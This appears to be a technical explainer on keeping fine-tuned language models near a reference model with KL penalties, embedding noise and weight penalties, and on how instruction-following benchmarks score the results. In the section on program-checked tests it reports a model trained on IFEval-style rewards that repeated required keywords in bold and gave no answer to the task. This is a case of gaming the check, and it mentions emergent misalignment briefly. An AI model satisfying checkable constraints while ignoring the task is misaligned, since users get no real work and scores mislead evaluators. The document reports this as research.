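# Keeping a fine-tuned language model close to its base with KL penalties and training noise, and what this does to instruction-following

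## What do these methods guard against, and how is instruction-following measured?

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further, usually to improve it at some task or change how it responds. It can also weaken abilities the model already had and change behaviour the training didn't target. Remedies include a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy, and random noise in the training inputs. Both limit what the model learns from its new data. Published results conflict on whether they also limit its ability to follow instructions, partly because the experiments had different starting points and scoring methods.

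A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, based on a probability for every possible next token. Pre-training sets those probabilities by making the model predict the next token across a large body of text, and the result is called a base model. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) call base models text-completion models in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, and point to a mismatch between predicting the next token and doing what a user wants.

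Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same kind of training on a much smaller set of instructions, each paired with an example response. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, write the usual loss, the number that training pushes down, as

L = −Σⱼ log P(Cⱼ | I, C₁, …, Cⱼ₋₁)

where I is the instruction and Cⱼ is the j-th token of the example response. Pushing L down means raising the probability of each token of the example, given everything before it. The instruction serves as context and adds nothing to the loss.

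In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers instead of learning from example responses. A program or a second model scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scoring model has learned from people's choices between answers. A model that has learned to follow instructions through example responses, reinforcement learning, or both is called an instruct model, and developers often fine-tune instruct models further.

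Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, show how a base model, LLaMA-13B, and Vicuna-13B, which they made from it by fine-tuning on conversations, respond to the same instructions. They asked both models a multiple-choice question about what happens to the money supply if the Federal Reserve buys bonds, and requested only the answer. LLaMA wrote a sentence about the Federal Reserve buying bonds to increase the money supply, which would fit well enough as the next line of an economics text. Vicuna gave option (A). Asked for three examples of the effect on daily life, LLaMA wrote a numbered list that repeated "increasing the money supply" in every item, while Vicuna wrote about interest rates, inflation and employment.

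The base model answers open-ended prompts poorly, mainly for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. Shi and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B and its instruct version, Llama-2-7B-Chat, on 18 conventional tasks, including knowledge, reasoning and translation, and the two averaged 49.32 and 49.15. On MT-Bench, where a judge model marks open-ended answers out of 10, they scored 1.16 and 6.63.

### Drift, wanted and unwanted

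Drift is any change in a model's behaviour away from a reference model, the frozen copy it is compared with. Some drift is the purpose of fine-tuning, as when a base model learns to answer questions.

The same fine-tuning run that improves instruction-following can also make a model worse at other tasks. When Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 5,305 examples, its MT-Bench score rose from 1.16 to 3.62, but its average on the conventional tasks fell from 49.32 to 45.29. Its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, fell from 38.80 to 26.80. Losing an ability through fine-tuning is called forgetting. A lower score doesn't prove that the ability is gone, since a model with a new answering style may fail a test that expects the old format, but the effect on a user is much the same.

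These methods also guard against overfitting, in which the model learns accidents of its training set, such as typical length, formatting and exact wording, along with the intended behavior. In *NEFTune*, Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave fine-tuned models prompts from their own training data and measured how many words and phrases the answers shared, in order, with the training examples. After ordinary SFT, the overlap was high enough that they concluded standard recipes overfit significantly and lead models to reproduce some training responses exactly.

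Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that the training data never addressed. Chatterjee and colleagues compared the probabilities that models assigned to prompts and responses before and after ordinary SFT. Although the loss covers only the responses, their probability barely changed in most of the models, while the probability of the prompts fell. The researchers suspect that this fall hurts the models' understanding of instructions. A more alarming case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples produces broadly harmful behaviour.

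A KL penalty that uses the base model as its reference penalizes wanted and unwanted changes alike. Replying "(A)" instead of adding another sentence of economics shifts the output probabilities, and so does getting a sum wrong that the base model got right. The training loss does not separate wanted from unwanted changes either, because it favours the exact wording of the examples as well as the general habit of answering. Embedding noise adds small random numbers to the vectors that represent the input tokens, and does not measure distance from a reference. Jain and colleagues hypothesize that it makes the model fit the details of the training set less closely.

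### Acquiring the ability and keeping it

Asking whether the constraint hurts instruction-following can mean asking whether a base model can still learn to follow instructions under the constraint, or whether a model that already follows them keeps doing so through further training.

Final scores can hide which of the two an experiment addressed. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat without noise on Evol-Instruct, a set of 70,000 fairly complex instructions. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older model, the base model finished at 70.34% and the chat model at 74.44%. These scores are similar, but the chat model had started at 71.37%, while Shi and colleagues measured the untuned base model at 0.01 on the same version of the test. A constraint strict enough to prevent any change would have left the chat model at 71.37% and the base model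 near zero.

The choice of reference model matters as much as the strength of the KL penalty. A penalty toward a base model discourages instruction-following, because following instructions departs from the base model's behavior, whereas a penalty toward an instruct model helps preserve it. If a base model fails to learn to follow instructions under a KL penalty, that is therefore weak evidence that the same penalty would harm an instruct model. Similarly, if the penalty preserves an instruct model's behavior, that is weak evidence that a base model could have learned to follow instructions under it.

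### Tests with a judge

AlpacaEval consists of 805 instructions. The model under test and a comparison model each answer every instruction, and a judge model picks the better answer. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the model under test, so 50% means the two models are tied. In AlpacaEval 1.0, the comparison model is Text-Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the judge is GPT-4. In version 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo is both the comparison model and the judge. Scores from the two versions are not interchangeable. Shi and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 79.04% on 1.0 and 6.48% on 2.0. Researchers also change the judge. For example, Chatterjee and colleagues ran version 1.0 with GPT-4o-mini.

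The test's best-known flaw is a bias toward long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by changing only GPT-4 Turbo's prompt. The model scores 50% against itself by construction, but it scored 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. This matters for embedding noise because models trained with NEFTune write longer answers.

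Dubois and colleagues' remedy is a length-controlled score. They fit a regression to the judge's past choices:

P(win) = logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b)γₓ]

The θ terms stand for the general quality of the model m and the comparison model b. Δ is the difference in length between their answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and tanh makes extra length count for less and less. The last term accounts for the difficulty of instruction x. Setting the length term to zero and recomputing the win rate estimates how the model would have done if both answers had been equally long. This narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rates to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correlation with rankings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between answers from two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

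The correction is partial. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled score ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length requested. Judges also differ in their preferences. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), several judge models, including a Llama model, preferred padded answers, while a Claude model leaned towards shorter ones and GPT-4o was close to neutral. We therefore can't assume that a score from one judge would hold under another without checking.

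MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 usually grades each of the 160 answers from 1 to 10, and the score is the average. The follow-ups test whether a model can revise or build on its earlier answer, which AlpacaEval does not test. MT-Bench is also small, so a gap of 0.1 between two models' scores is a total difference of 16 points across all the answers.

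GPT-4 is a decent substitute for human judges. Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, it agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. It is less reliable on facts and maths. It marked a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials on maths questions, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a worked reference answer. In the Federal Reserve example, Vicuna's answer said that bond purchases push interest rates up, when they usually push them down, and GPT-4 called the answer "relevant and accurate".

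### Tests with a program

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces IFEval, which checks answers with short programs instead of a judge. Its 541 prompts contain 25 types of instruction, such as a word limit, a required keyword, JSON output or a ban on commas. The paper reports the share of single instructions that a model followed and the share of prompts in which it followed every instruction. Both measures have a strict and a loose version. The loose version ignores things like bold type or an opening "Sure, here it is", but it sometimes passes an answer that broke a word limit.

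The two kinds of test can give very different results. Suppose two models are asked to explain why leaves turn red in autumn, in fewer than 60 words and without commas. One writes three clear paragraphs on chlorophyll and sugars that break both limits. The other writes two flat sentences that respect them. An AlpacaEval-style judge is given the whole prompt and might mark down the long answer, but it isn't required to, and it generally tends to favor detail. The long answer may well win there, even though it would fail both checks on IFEval.

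A model can also satisfy the checkable constraints in a prompt while ignoring the task. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a model trained by reinforcement learning with IFEval-style checks as the reward. Given a problem about pricing flowers that also required certain keywords, the model repeated the keywords in bold and offered no solution. After this kind of training, the instruct model Tülu 3 8B rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval, while its AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, reached 87.8 on IFEval but had a win rate of 1.1% on AlpacaEval 2, so it follows instructions well by the first measure and poorly by the second.

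Even without such deliberate training, the tests reward different things. Chatterjee and colleagues fine-tuned 525 models, varying the weights on the prompt and response parts of the loss. IFEval scores tended to peak at a lower response weight than AlpacaEval scores (0.43 versus 0.64 on average).

IFEval has also become easy. By 2025, Pyatkin and colleagues noted, models with as few as 2 billion parameters were passing 80%, and many had overfitted to its 25 instruction types. Their replacement, IFBench, has 58 new ones, and leading models of the time scored below 50%. More successors have followed. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, compare the main ones with their own LIFT-Bench:

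| Test | Prompts | Most requirements in one prompt | Checks the content of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 541 | 3 | no |
| IFBench | 300 | 2 | no |
| ComplexBench | 1,150 | 5 | yes |
| AdvancedIF | 1,645 | 10 | yes |
| MOSAIC | 4,000 | 20 | no |
| ComplexConstraints | 75 | 40 | yes |
| LIFT-Bench | 784 | 80 | yes |

After Goldstein and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-7B model on the training set that accompanies IFBench, its IFBench score rose from 0.270 to 0.430, but its scores on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench slipped and its median answer on held-out prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5. Checking an answer's content requires a judge, and judges make errors. LIFT-Bench's judge matched human annotators with an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 would be perfect. Current models can still improve on LIFT-Bench. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 when each requirement applied to a named section of a document,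 but only 0.71 when all of them applied to the whole response.

IFEval is still used in 2026, often alongside a harder test. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports it with IFBench and FollowBench, which relies on a judge model. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), careful selection of training data raised scores for knowledge and answer quality, but the gains did not carry over to IFEval. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) points out that most program-checked tests still focus on English.

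Earlier work on noise and KL penalties relied on judges instead. Jain and colleagues evaluated NEFTune with AlpacaEval and four multiple-choice tests. Shi and colleagues, who tried both NEFTune and a KL penalty, used MT-Bench and the two versions of AlpacaEval for open-ended answers. Neither paper used IFEval, so their results tell us far more about how a judge rates a model's answers than about whether the model keeps to a word limit.

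## How does a KL penalty hold a fine-tuned model near its reference model?

A KL penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows as the trained model's next-token probabilities move away from the reference model's. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, the KL divergence is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) · log[P(x) / Q(x)]

The KL divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is the sum, over every outcome x, of P(x) times the logarithm of P(x)/Q(x). It is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise.

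Suppose someone gives a base model a question, and the model can either answer it or continue the text in some other way, for instance by writing more questions. The reference model answers with probability 0.1 and continues with probability 0.9. After some fine-tuning, the trained model does each with probability 0.5. Using natural logarithms,

KL(trained ‖ reference) = 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) ≈ 0.80 − 0.29 = 0.51

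KL(reference ‖ trained) = 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) ≈ −0.16 + 0.53 = 0.37

The order of the two models changes the KL divergence. It is called reverse KL when the trained model comes first and forward KL when the reference model does. KL divergence lacks the formal properties of a distance, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, although practitioners often call it "KL distance".

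Reverse KL is large when the trained model gives a lot of probability to text that is unlikely under the reference model, while forward KL is large when it gives little probability to text that is likely under the reference model. If the reference model answers 10% of the time and continues the text 90% of the time, and the trained model always answers, reverse KL is log(1/0.1), or 2.30. Forward KL is infinite because the trained model never continues the text.

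### One training step

In supervised fine-tuning, the loss with a KL penalty is

L = Σₜ [−log p(yₜ) + λ · KLₜ]

The first term is the ordinary SFT (cross-entropy) loss, where p(yₜ) is the trained model's probability of the t-th token of the example response. KLₜ is the KL divergence between the trained and reference models' next-token distributions at that position, in whichever direction the researchers have chosen, and λ is the penalty's weight.

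A training step starts with a forward pass, in which the trained model processes an instruction and its example response and produces a distribution over the whole vocabulary at every position. The frozen reference model does the same with the same text. The training program uses the trained model's probability for each example token to compute the cross-entropy, compares the two models' full distributions to compute the KL term, and adds the results. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which is how much the total would change with each weight, and the program adjusts the trained model's weights to lower the total.

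The gradient is easiest to follow at the model's last layer, where every possible token has a score that the model converts into a probability. Let p be the trained model's probability for a token and r the reference model's, and let d be 1 for the example token and 0 for every other. With forward KL, the gradient for that token's score is

(p − d) + λ · (p − r)

Training moves the score in the opposite direction, so the first part pulls p toward the example and the second pulls it toward the reference model. If training starts from the reference model, p equals r and the second part is zero. The first step is therefore identical to ordinary SFT, and the penalty has an effect only once the model has moved away from the reference. This also holds for reverse KL.

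The extra forward pass makes training slower. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) assume that a forward and a backward pass take equal compute, so a step with the penalty takes 1.5 times as much compute as one without it. With the penalty, standard fine-tuning also has to keep two copies of the model in memory.

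A low-rank adapter (LoRA) removes the need for a second copy of the model. It is a small set of added weights, arranged as products of thin matrices, that training adjusts while the original weights stay frozen. In Riemer and colleagues' experiments, the adapter was always less than 0.5% of the size of the model. Switching the adapter off turns the trained model back into the reference model, so both can use the same original weights in memory. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) describes computing the penalty this way.

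Adapters clearly save memory. Riemer and colleagues also expect them to keep the extra computation small, but this is less obvious. The two passes produce different intermediate values from the first adapted layer onwards, so the computer has to run both. The trick works only when the reference is the model that the adapter sits on. Someone who fine-tunes an instruct model but wants to penalize distance from the original base model still needs to load a second model.

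### Where training would settle

For forward KL, there is an exact formula for the best compromise between the data and the reference model. It assumes unlimited capacity, meaning that the model can set its probabilities in each context without affecting any other. Let d(x) now be the share of training examples in which token x comes next in a given context. The loss in that context is

−Σₓ d(x) · log p(x) + λ · Σₓ r(x) · log[r(x) / p(x)]

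The part with r(x) · log r(x) doesn't depend on the trained model, so training can ignore it. What remains is

−Σₓ [d(x) + λ · r(x)] · log p(x)

This is 1 + λ times an ordinary cross-entropy loss whose target is a mixture of the data and the reference model. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the target, so the optimum is

p(x) = [d(x) + λ · r(x)] / (1 + λ)

A forward KL penalty has the same effect as changing the training targets. With λ = 1, the target is an equal mix of the data and the reference model's predictions.

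Speech researchers used this equivalence before large language models existed. *KL-Divergence Regularized Deep Neural Network Adaptation For Improved Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2013) adapts a very large network using small sets of recordings while keeping its output probabilities close to those of the unadapted network. It reports relative error reductions of 2% to 30%. *Empirical Evaluation of Speaker Adaptation on DNN based Acoustic Model* (2018) writes the same loss with a weight of 1 − ρ on the data and ρ on the original network. Here ρ equals λ/(1 + λ), so a ρ of 0.5 corresponds to a λ of 1, and the two weights aren't directly comparable.

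Reverse KL has no comparably simple formula. Return to the model that can either answer or continue, and suppose that the training data always answers. If p is the trained model's probability of answering, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

λ · p · log[9p / (1 − p)] = 1

The 9 is the reference model's probability of continuing divided by its probability of answering. A computer can solve this equation numerically for any λ. The table shows the resulting probability of answering under each direction of KL. These values illustrate the arithmetic and were not measured from a real model.

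| λ | Probability of answering, forward KL | Probability of answering, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.9996 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

Under forward KL, the chance that the model fails to answer is 0.9λ/(1 + λ), which rises gradually from about 1% at λ = 0.01 to 8% at 0.1 and 45% at 1. Under reverse KL, the chance is practically zero at λ = 0.01, 0.04% at 0.1, and 52% at 1. It rises so abruptly because, for small λ, it is roughly 9 · e^(−1/λ).

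With reverse KL and λ = 0.1, a model that always answers has no cross-entropy loss and a penalty of 0.23, while a model that hasn't moved from the reference has no penalty but a cross-entropy loss of 2.30. Always answering therefore gives a much lower total loss. With λ = 1, the penalty for always answering rises to 2.30, so the two models have the same total loss. The lowest total, 1.20, comes from a model about halfway between them.

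Forward KL has a noticeable effect at much lower weights than reverse KL because its gradient is larger when the model is confident. Once the model answers with probability 0.99, the cross-entropy pushes the score for answering upwards with a strength of only 0.01. Forward KL pulls it back with a strength of 0.89λ, and reverse KL with a strength of about 0.07λ. At λ = 0.1, these are 0.089 and about 0.007, so only forward KL is strong enough to bring the score back down.

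In a two-outcome example, a reverse KL penalty doesn't hinder learning at a penalty weight of 0.01 or 0.1, but at 1 it stops the model from learning to answer. Testing only the smaller weights, or only 1, would miss this change. Shi and colleagues found a similar jump between 0.1 and 1 when they applied reverse KL to a base model, though the similarity doesn't establish that the cause is the same.

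The decoding method used in a test can exaggerate the effect further. Many evaluations use greedy decoding, in which the model always produces its most probable next token. If the choice between answering and continuing depended on a single token, a model that assigned the answering token a probability of 0.55 would answer every time, while one that assigned it 0.48 never would.

Real models don't match these formulas exactly. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct about news events from after its training, using forward KL with weights (λ) from 0.1 to 1. With one correct answer per question, the mixture formula gives the correct token a probability of at least 0.5 at all of these weights, so greedy decoding should still produce it. But in their tests, which used greedy decoding on held-out questions, accuracy was about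 the same as with ordinary SFT at λ = 0.1 and substantially lower from 0.3 upwards.

The formula describes a model after unlimited training, and only on contexts in the training data. A real model is trained for a limited time and has to generalize to new questions, so a penalty can do more harm in practice than the formula implies.

### Choices that make studies hard to compare

Two papers on "SFT with a KL penalty" can describe quite different experiments, because the reference model, the direction of the KL divergence, the weight of the penalty, and the text it is computed on can all vary.

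| Work | Reference model | Direction | Weight | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | base model | reverse | 0.01 to 1 | task data |
| Riemer and colleagues | instruct model | reverse | tuned | task data |
| Kaczér and colleagues | instruct model | not specified in the formula | 0.1 | task data |
| Zhu and colleagues | instruct model | forward | 0.1 to 1 | task data |
| Usual practice in reinforcement learning, according to Lambert | usually an instruct model | reverse | set against a reward | on-policy data |

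The three papers do not all test the same constraint, because "base model" can refer to different kinds of reference model. Riemer and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both describe a penalty toward the "base model", meaning the model before their own fine-tuning. In the experiments listed here, that model had already learned to follow instructions. Shi and colleagues' reference was a pre-trained model that had not.

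Researchers also use "forward" and "reverse" to describe the distance from the training target, which makes direction more confusing. Lambert shows that ordinary SFT minimizes forward KL from the data to the model, even without a penalty. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compares directions in this sense, using a toy problem in which one peak of a distribution represents old knowledge and another represents a new task. When the trained distribution could have only one peak, forward KL caused less forgetting. For the same gain of 0.9 on the new task, performance on the old one fell by 0.64 with forward KL and 0.70 with reverse KL. Reverse KL caused less forgetting when the trained distribution could have several peaks.

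These results are about how the model approaches its target, so they don't settle which direction of KL is better for a penalty that holds it near a reference. Zhu and colleagues' finding that reverse KL lowered accuracy doesn't settle this either, because in their method the model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the correct answer.

The effect of a given penalty weight depends heavily on the direction of the KL divergence. In the two-outcome example, λ = 0.1 leaves the model with an 8% chance of not answering under forward KL and a 0.04% chance under reverse KL. A λ of 0.1 also does not correspond to a β of 0.1 in reinforcement learning, where the penalty competes with a reward that can be on any scale.

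The choice of text matters because the penalty acts directly only on the text where training computes it. The task data is convenient because the trained model has to read it anyway. There is also some evidence that drift on this data indicates drift elsewhere. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the KL divergence between a model before and after fine-tuning, measured on the new task, reliably predicts how much the model has forgotten about other tasks. Lambert reports an R² of 0.96 for this relationship, where 1 would be a perfect fit. However, the relationship was found by comparing finished models, so it doesn't guarantee that a penalty on the task data will protect every other ability.

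When the penalty is computed on task data, both models are given the example response up to each position, including its opening words. Once a response has begun with "Interest rates usually fall because", even a base model is likely to continue it as an answer, so much of the penalty on answering may come from the first few tokens. The penalty also never covers the mistakes and odd turns that the trained model would produce if it wrote the response itself.

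Researchers can instead compute the penalty on separate text, chosen to represent the behaviour they want to keep. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes an example from unlearning, which is training a model to lose specific knowledge. One part of the loss changes the model's responses to questions it should no longer answer, and another part can use KL divergence to keep the model near the reference model on material it should retain. The two parts act on different prompts, so the penalty doesn't directly oppose the intended change. How well the penalty preserves the behaviour researchers want to keep depends on how well the separate text covers it.

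With on-policy data, the trained model writes a response, and both models then compute the probability of each token in it. Lambert describes the usual shortcut of taking log p − log r for the tokens the model produced instead of summing over the whole vocabulary. The average of this difference over many samples is the reverse KL, but a single sample can be far off. In the first example above, where the trained model answers half the time, the true value is 0.51, but a response that answers gives 1.61 and one that continues gives −0.59. On-policy data covers the text the model writes, but generating it takes much longer than reading a prepared response.

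### Distance in weights and activations

The simplest alternative to penalizing changes in output probabilities is L2 regularization toward the starting point, which penalizes the squared change in the model's weights. It needs no second forward pass, but it treats every weight as equally important, even though a small change to some weights may affect the output far more than a large change to others.

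For small changes, KL divergence amounts to a weighted version of the same idea. Riemer and colleagues use the approximation

KL ≈ ½ · φᵀFφ

where φ is the change in the weights and F, the Fisher information matrix, captures how sensitive the output probabilities are to each combination of changes. Changes that affect the output more therefore count more.

Forward and reverse KL have the same approximation near the reference model, so the choice between them matters little there. If the probability of answering moves only from 0.10 to 0.12, reverse KL is 0.0021 and forward KL is 0.0020. The two differ substantially when the model has to change a lot, as a base model does when it learns to answer questions. An instruct model that needs only a small adjustment may never move far enough for the difference to matter.

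A penalty can also apply to activations, the intermediate values inside the network. Kaczér and colleagues test one such method, LDIFS, which runs the same text through the original and trained models and penalizes the squared distance between their activations at every fifth layer. Unlike a KL penalty, LDIFS can penalize changes in the model's internal processing even when its next-token probabilities stay the same.

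## Does a KL penalty stop a base model from learning to follow instructions?

A strong enough KL penalty can stop a base model from learning to follow instructions. In the main experiment that compared several penalty weights, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with a reverse KL penalty toward the untuned base model. They concluded that the penalty "compromises the model's ability to follow instructions", but their results support this only at the heaviest of the three weights they tried. The two lighter penalties did little harm, although they didn't protect the model's other abilities either.

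### What the experiment found

The researchers used two datasets. LIMA is a carefully curated set of 1,030 examples whose responses are on average more than ten times as long as their instructions. The other dataset has much shorter responses and consists of 9,229 examples selected from Dolly, a larger instruction dataset. The researchers measured instruction-following with AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's responses with GPT-4 Turbo's, and other abilities with the mean score on 18 conventional benchmarks.

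| Fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B | Mean of 18 benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.32 | 0.01% |
| LIMA, no penalty | 48.79 | 2.58% |
| LIMA, λ = 0.01 | 48.81 | 2.58% |
| LIMA, λ = 0.1 | 48.77 | 2.44% |
| LIMA, λ = 1 | 49.26 | 0.06% |
| Dolly selection, no penalty | 45.54 | 2.28% |
| Dolly selection, λ = 1 | 49.31 | 0.04% |

At λ = 1, fine-tuning achieved almost nothing on AlpacaEval. The test has 805 instructions, so a win rate of 2.58% is about 21 wins and 0.06% is about half a win. The benchmark mean stayed within 0.06 points of the base model's after fine-tuning on LIMA and within 0.01 after fine-tuning on Dolly.

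Both results probably occurred because fine-tuning hardly changed the model. If the penalty had damaged the model, the benchmark scores would probably have fallen too. The penalty kept the model from learning to follow instructions. The word "compromises" misleadingly suggests that the model lost this ability, but the base model had almost none to lose, with a win rate of 0.01%.

AlpacaEval 2.0 is also poor at distinguishing between models this weak. After ordinary SFT on LIMA, Llama-2-7B won 33.06% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 1.0, which uses an older opponent, but only 2.58% on version 2.0. A model that had learned to give short, clumsy answers could therefore score close to zero on 2.0 and noticeably higher on 1.0. Shi and colleagues report only 2.0 scores for the models they trained with a penalty. We can't tell from a score of 0.06% whether the model had begun to answer at all, only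 that its answers almost never beat GPT-4 Turbo's.

Shi's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, reports the comparison at λ = 1 with the same numbers and conclusion. It is the same experiment, so it doesn't count as a replication.

### The weight of the penalty

The three weights come from an appendix. Its table doesn't specify the training data, but the scores at λ = 1 are identical to those for LIMA.

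Reducing λ from 1 to 0.1 restored nearly all of the gain from fine-tuning. The remaining difference, 2.44% against 2.58%, is about one win in 805 comparisons. If we count each comparison as a simple win or loss, the sampling error at this win rate is roughly half a percentage point, so the difference could easily be chance. At λ = 0.01 there was no difference.

These smaller weights barely changed the benchmark means, which stayed within 0.02 points of the mean without a penalty. But LIMA was a poor dataset for testing whether a penalty protects benchmark scores, because ordinary SFT on it lowered the mean by only 0.53 points. Ordinary SFT on the Dolly selection lowered the mean by 3.78 points, but the researchers tried only λ = 1 there, so we don't know whether a weight of 0.1 would have prevented some of that loss.

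Shi and colleagues tested no values of λ between 0.1 and 1, the range where the two-outcome example suggests the behaviour should change. In that example, the model still answered 85% of the time at λ = 0.3. At λ = 1, the penalty cancelled the whole benefit of always answering, and it would do so for any starting probability.

A penalty weight in that range might preserve the benchmark scores and still let the model learn. But if the model starts losing its old abilities as soon as the penalty is weak enough for it to learn new ones, no such weight exists. Testing three weights on one small dataset, with one model from 2023, isn't enough to tell which is true.

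Shi and colleagues also make a more modest claim, that a KL penalty "cannot easily address" overfitting in instruction tuning. This fits their results better, since none of the three weights gave both a useful AlpacaEval score and better benchmark scores. The broader claim, that KL penalties harm instruction-following, needs the qualification "at λ = 1".

### What the benchmark scores protect

The recovery on Dolly, from 45.54 to 49.31, may come partly from the model keeping its old way of writing answers, so it may be weaker evidence than it appears that the penalty prevents forgetting.

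Ordinary SFT on the Dolly selection slightly raised scores for language understanding and knowledge (63.91 to 64.10) and for safety and helpfulness. It lowered scores for commonsense reasoning (75.86 to 69.70), multilingual tasks (61.99 to 56.62), maths and code (13.32 to 7.96) and BIG-Bench Hard (38.80 to 32.19).

On BIG-Bench Hard, the scoring program cut off the model's output at the first blank line and searched for an answer after the words "the answer is". A fine-tuned model that reasons correctly but leaves a blank line before its answer gets no credit. A model held close to its base tends to keep its earlier format, so it avoids this loss even if fine-tuning would have left its reasoning intact. The published means don't show how much of the drop came from formatting. A test that accepted several formats would give a better idea of what λ = 1 preserved.

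### Training on the instructions as well

Shi and colleagues' own remedy for overfitting uses no reference model. They include the instruction tokens in the training loss, but not the fixed template text around them, so the model learns to predict the instruction as well as the response. On the Dolly selection, this raised the benchmark mean from 45.54 to 48.00 and the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate from 2.28% to 2.67%. It recovered about two-thirds of the drop in the benchmark mean without the collapse in win rate that came with λ = 1. The benchmark mean rose on all seven training sets, and AlpacaEval 1.0 scores rose on all but LIMA, where the fall was negligible (33.06% to 32.94%). The method worked best with long instructions and short responses, or with few training examples. Losses after training on LIMA give some direct evidence that it reduces overfitting. Compared with ordinary SFT, the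 average loss was higher on the training responses (1.45 against 1.37) but lower on responses from another dataset (1.17 against 1.32).

### How far a base model has to move

If learning to follow instructions required a model to move very far from its base, any KL penalty strong enough to matter would interfere with that learning. Measurements of drift during instruction tuning give mixed evidence on whether it does.

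*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) compares the base model Mistral-7B with two fine-tuned versions, one trained on 3 examples and the other on about 4,000, and with the base model given a prompt that demonstrates how to answer. The researchers ran all of them on the same 25 responses and computed the KL divergence from the unprompted base model at each token.

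Fine-tuning on just three examples moved the model far from the base, and fine-tuning on the larger dataset moved it further. In both cases, the divergence stayed above zero as the response went on, while with the prompt it quickly dropped to about zero.

A KL penalty conflicts with ordinary instruction tuning because, in the fine-tuned models, even a tiny dataset produces a large KL divergence from the base model. The conflict looks less severe in the prompted model, whose predictions are nearly the same as the base model's once a response is under way. This suggests that much of the drift in ordinary SFT isn't needed to get a model to answer. The extra drift could come from style, or from learning the exact wording of the examples, and a moderate penalty might remove some of it without affecting the model's ability to answer. However, training under a penalty may not produce a model that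 behaves like the prompted one, because training changes the weights and prompting doesn't.

The order in which models change during fine-tuning also gives some reason for optimism. In *Becoming self-instruct*, AlShikh, Daaboul and colleagues (2023) scored LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on how often their output had the form of a proper response as training progressed. The models learned this form relatively early. The objectivity of their answers, which was used to measure changes in content, changed most steeply around when the score levelled off. AlShikh and colleagues propose stopping training at that point, which limits drift without any penalty.

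A limit on drift could therefore let a base model learn the form of an answer while preventing some of the later changes. But the score measures form, and a well-formed answer can be wrong or unhelpful. Some of the later training may also improve answers in ways that AlpacaEval's judge would rate higher.

### Penalizing distance in the weights

In *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Hao, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained three newer base models, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on Dolly and found that a constraint on drift slightly improved instruction-following. They penalized the squared distance between the model's weights and the base model's, rather than KL divergence. They compared this with ordinary SFT and with a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which pulls them toward zero instead of toward the base model. They also tried averaging each penalized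 model's weights with its base model's after training.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 5.68 | 6.57 | 6.52 |
| Penalty on distance from the base | 5.78 | 6.68 | 6.65 |
| Penalty on size of the weights | 5.84 | 6.81 | 6.59 |
| Distance penalty, then averaging | 5.85 | 6.84 | 6.89 |
| Size penalty, then averaging | 5.96 | 7.10 | 6.83 |

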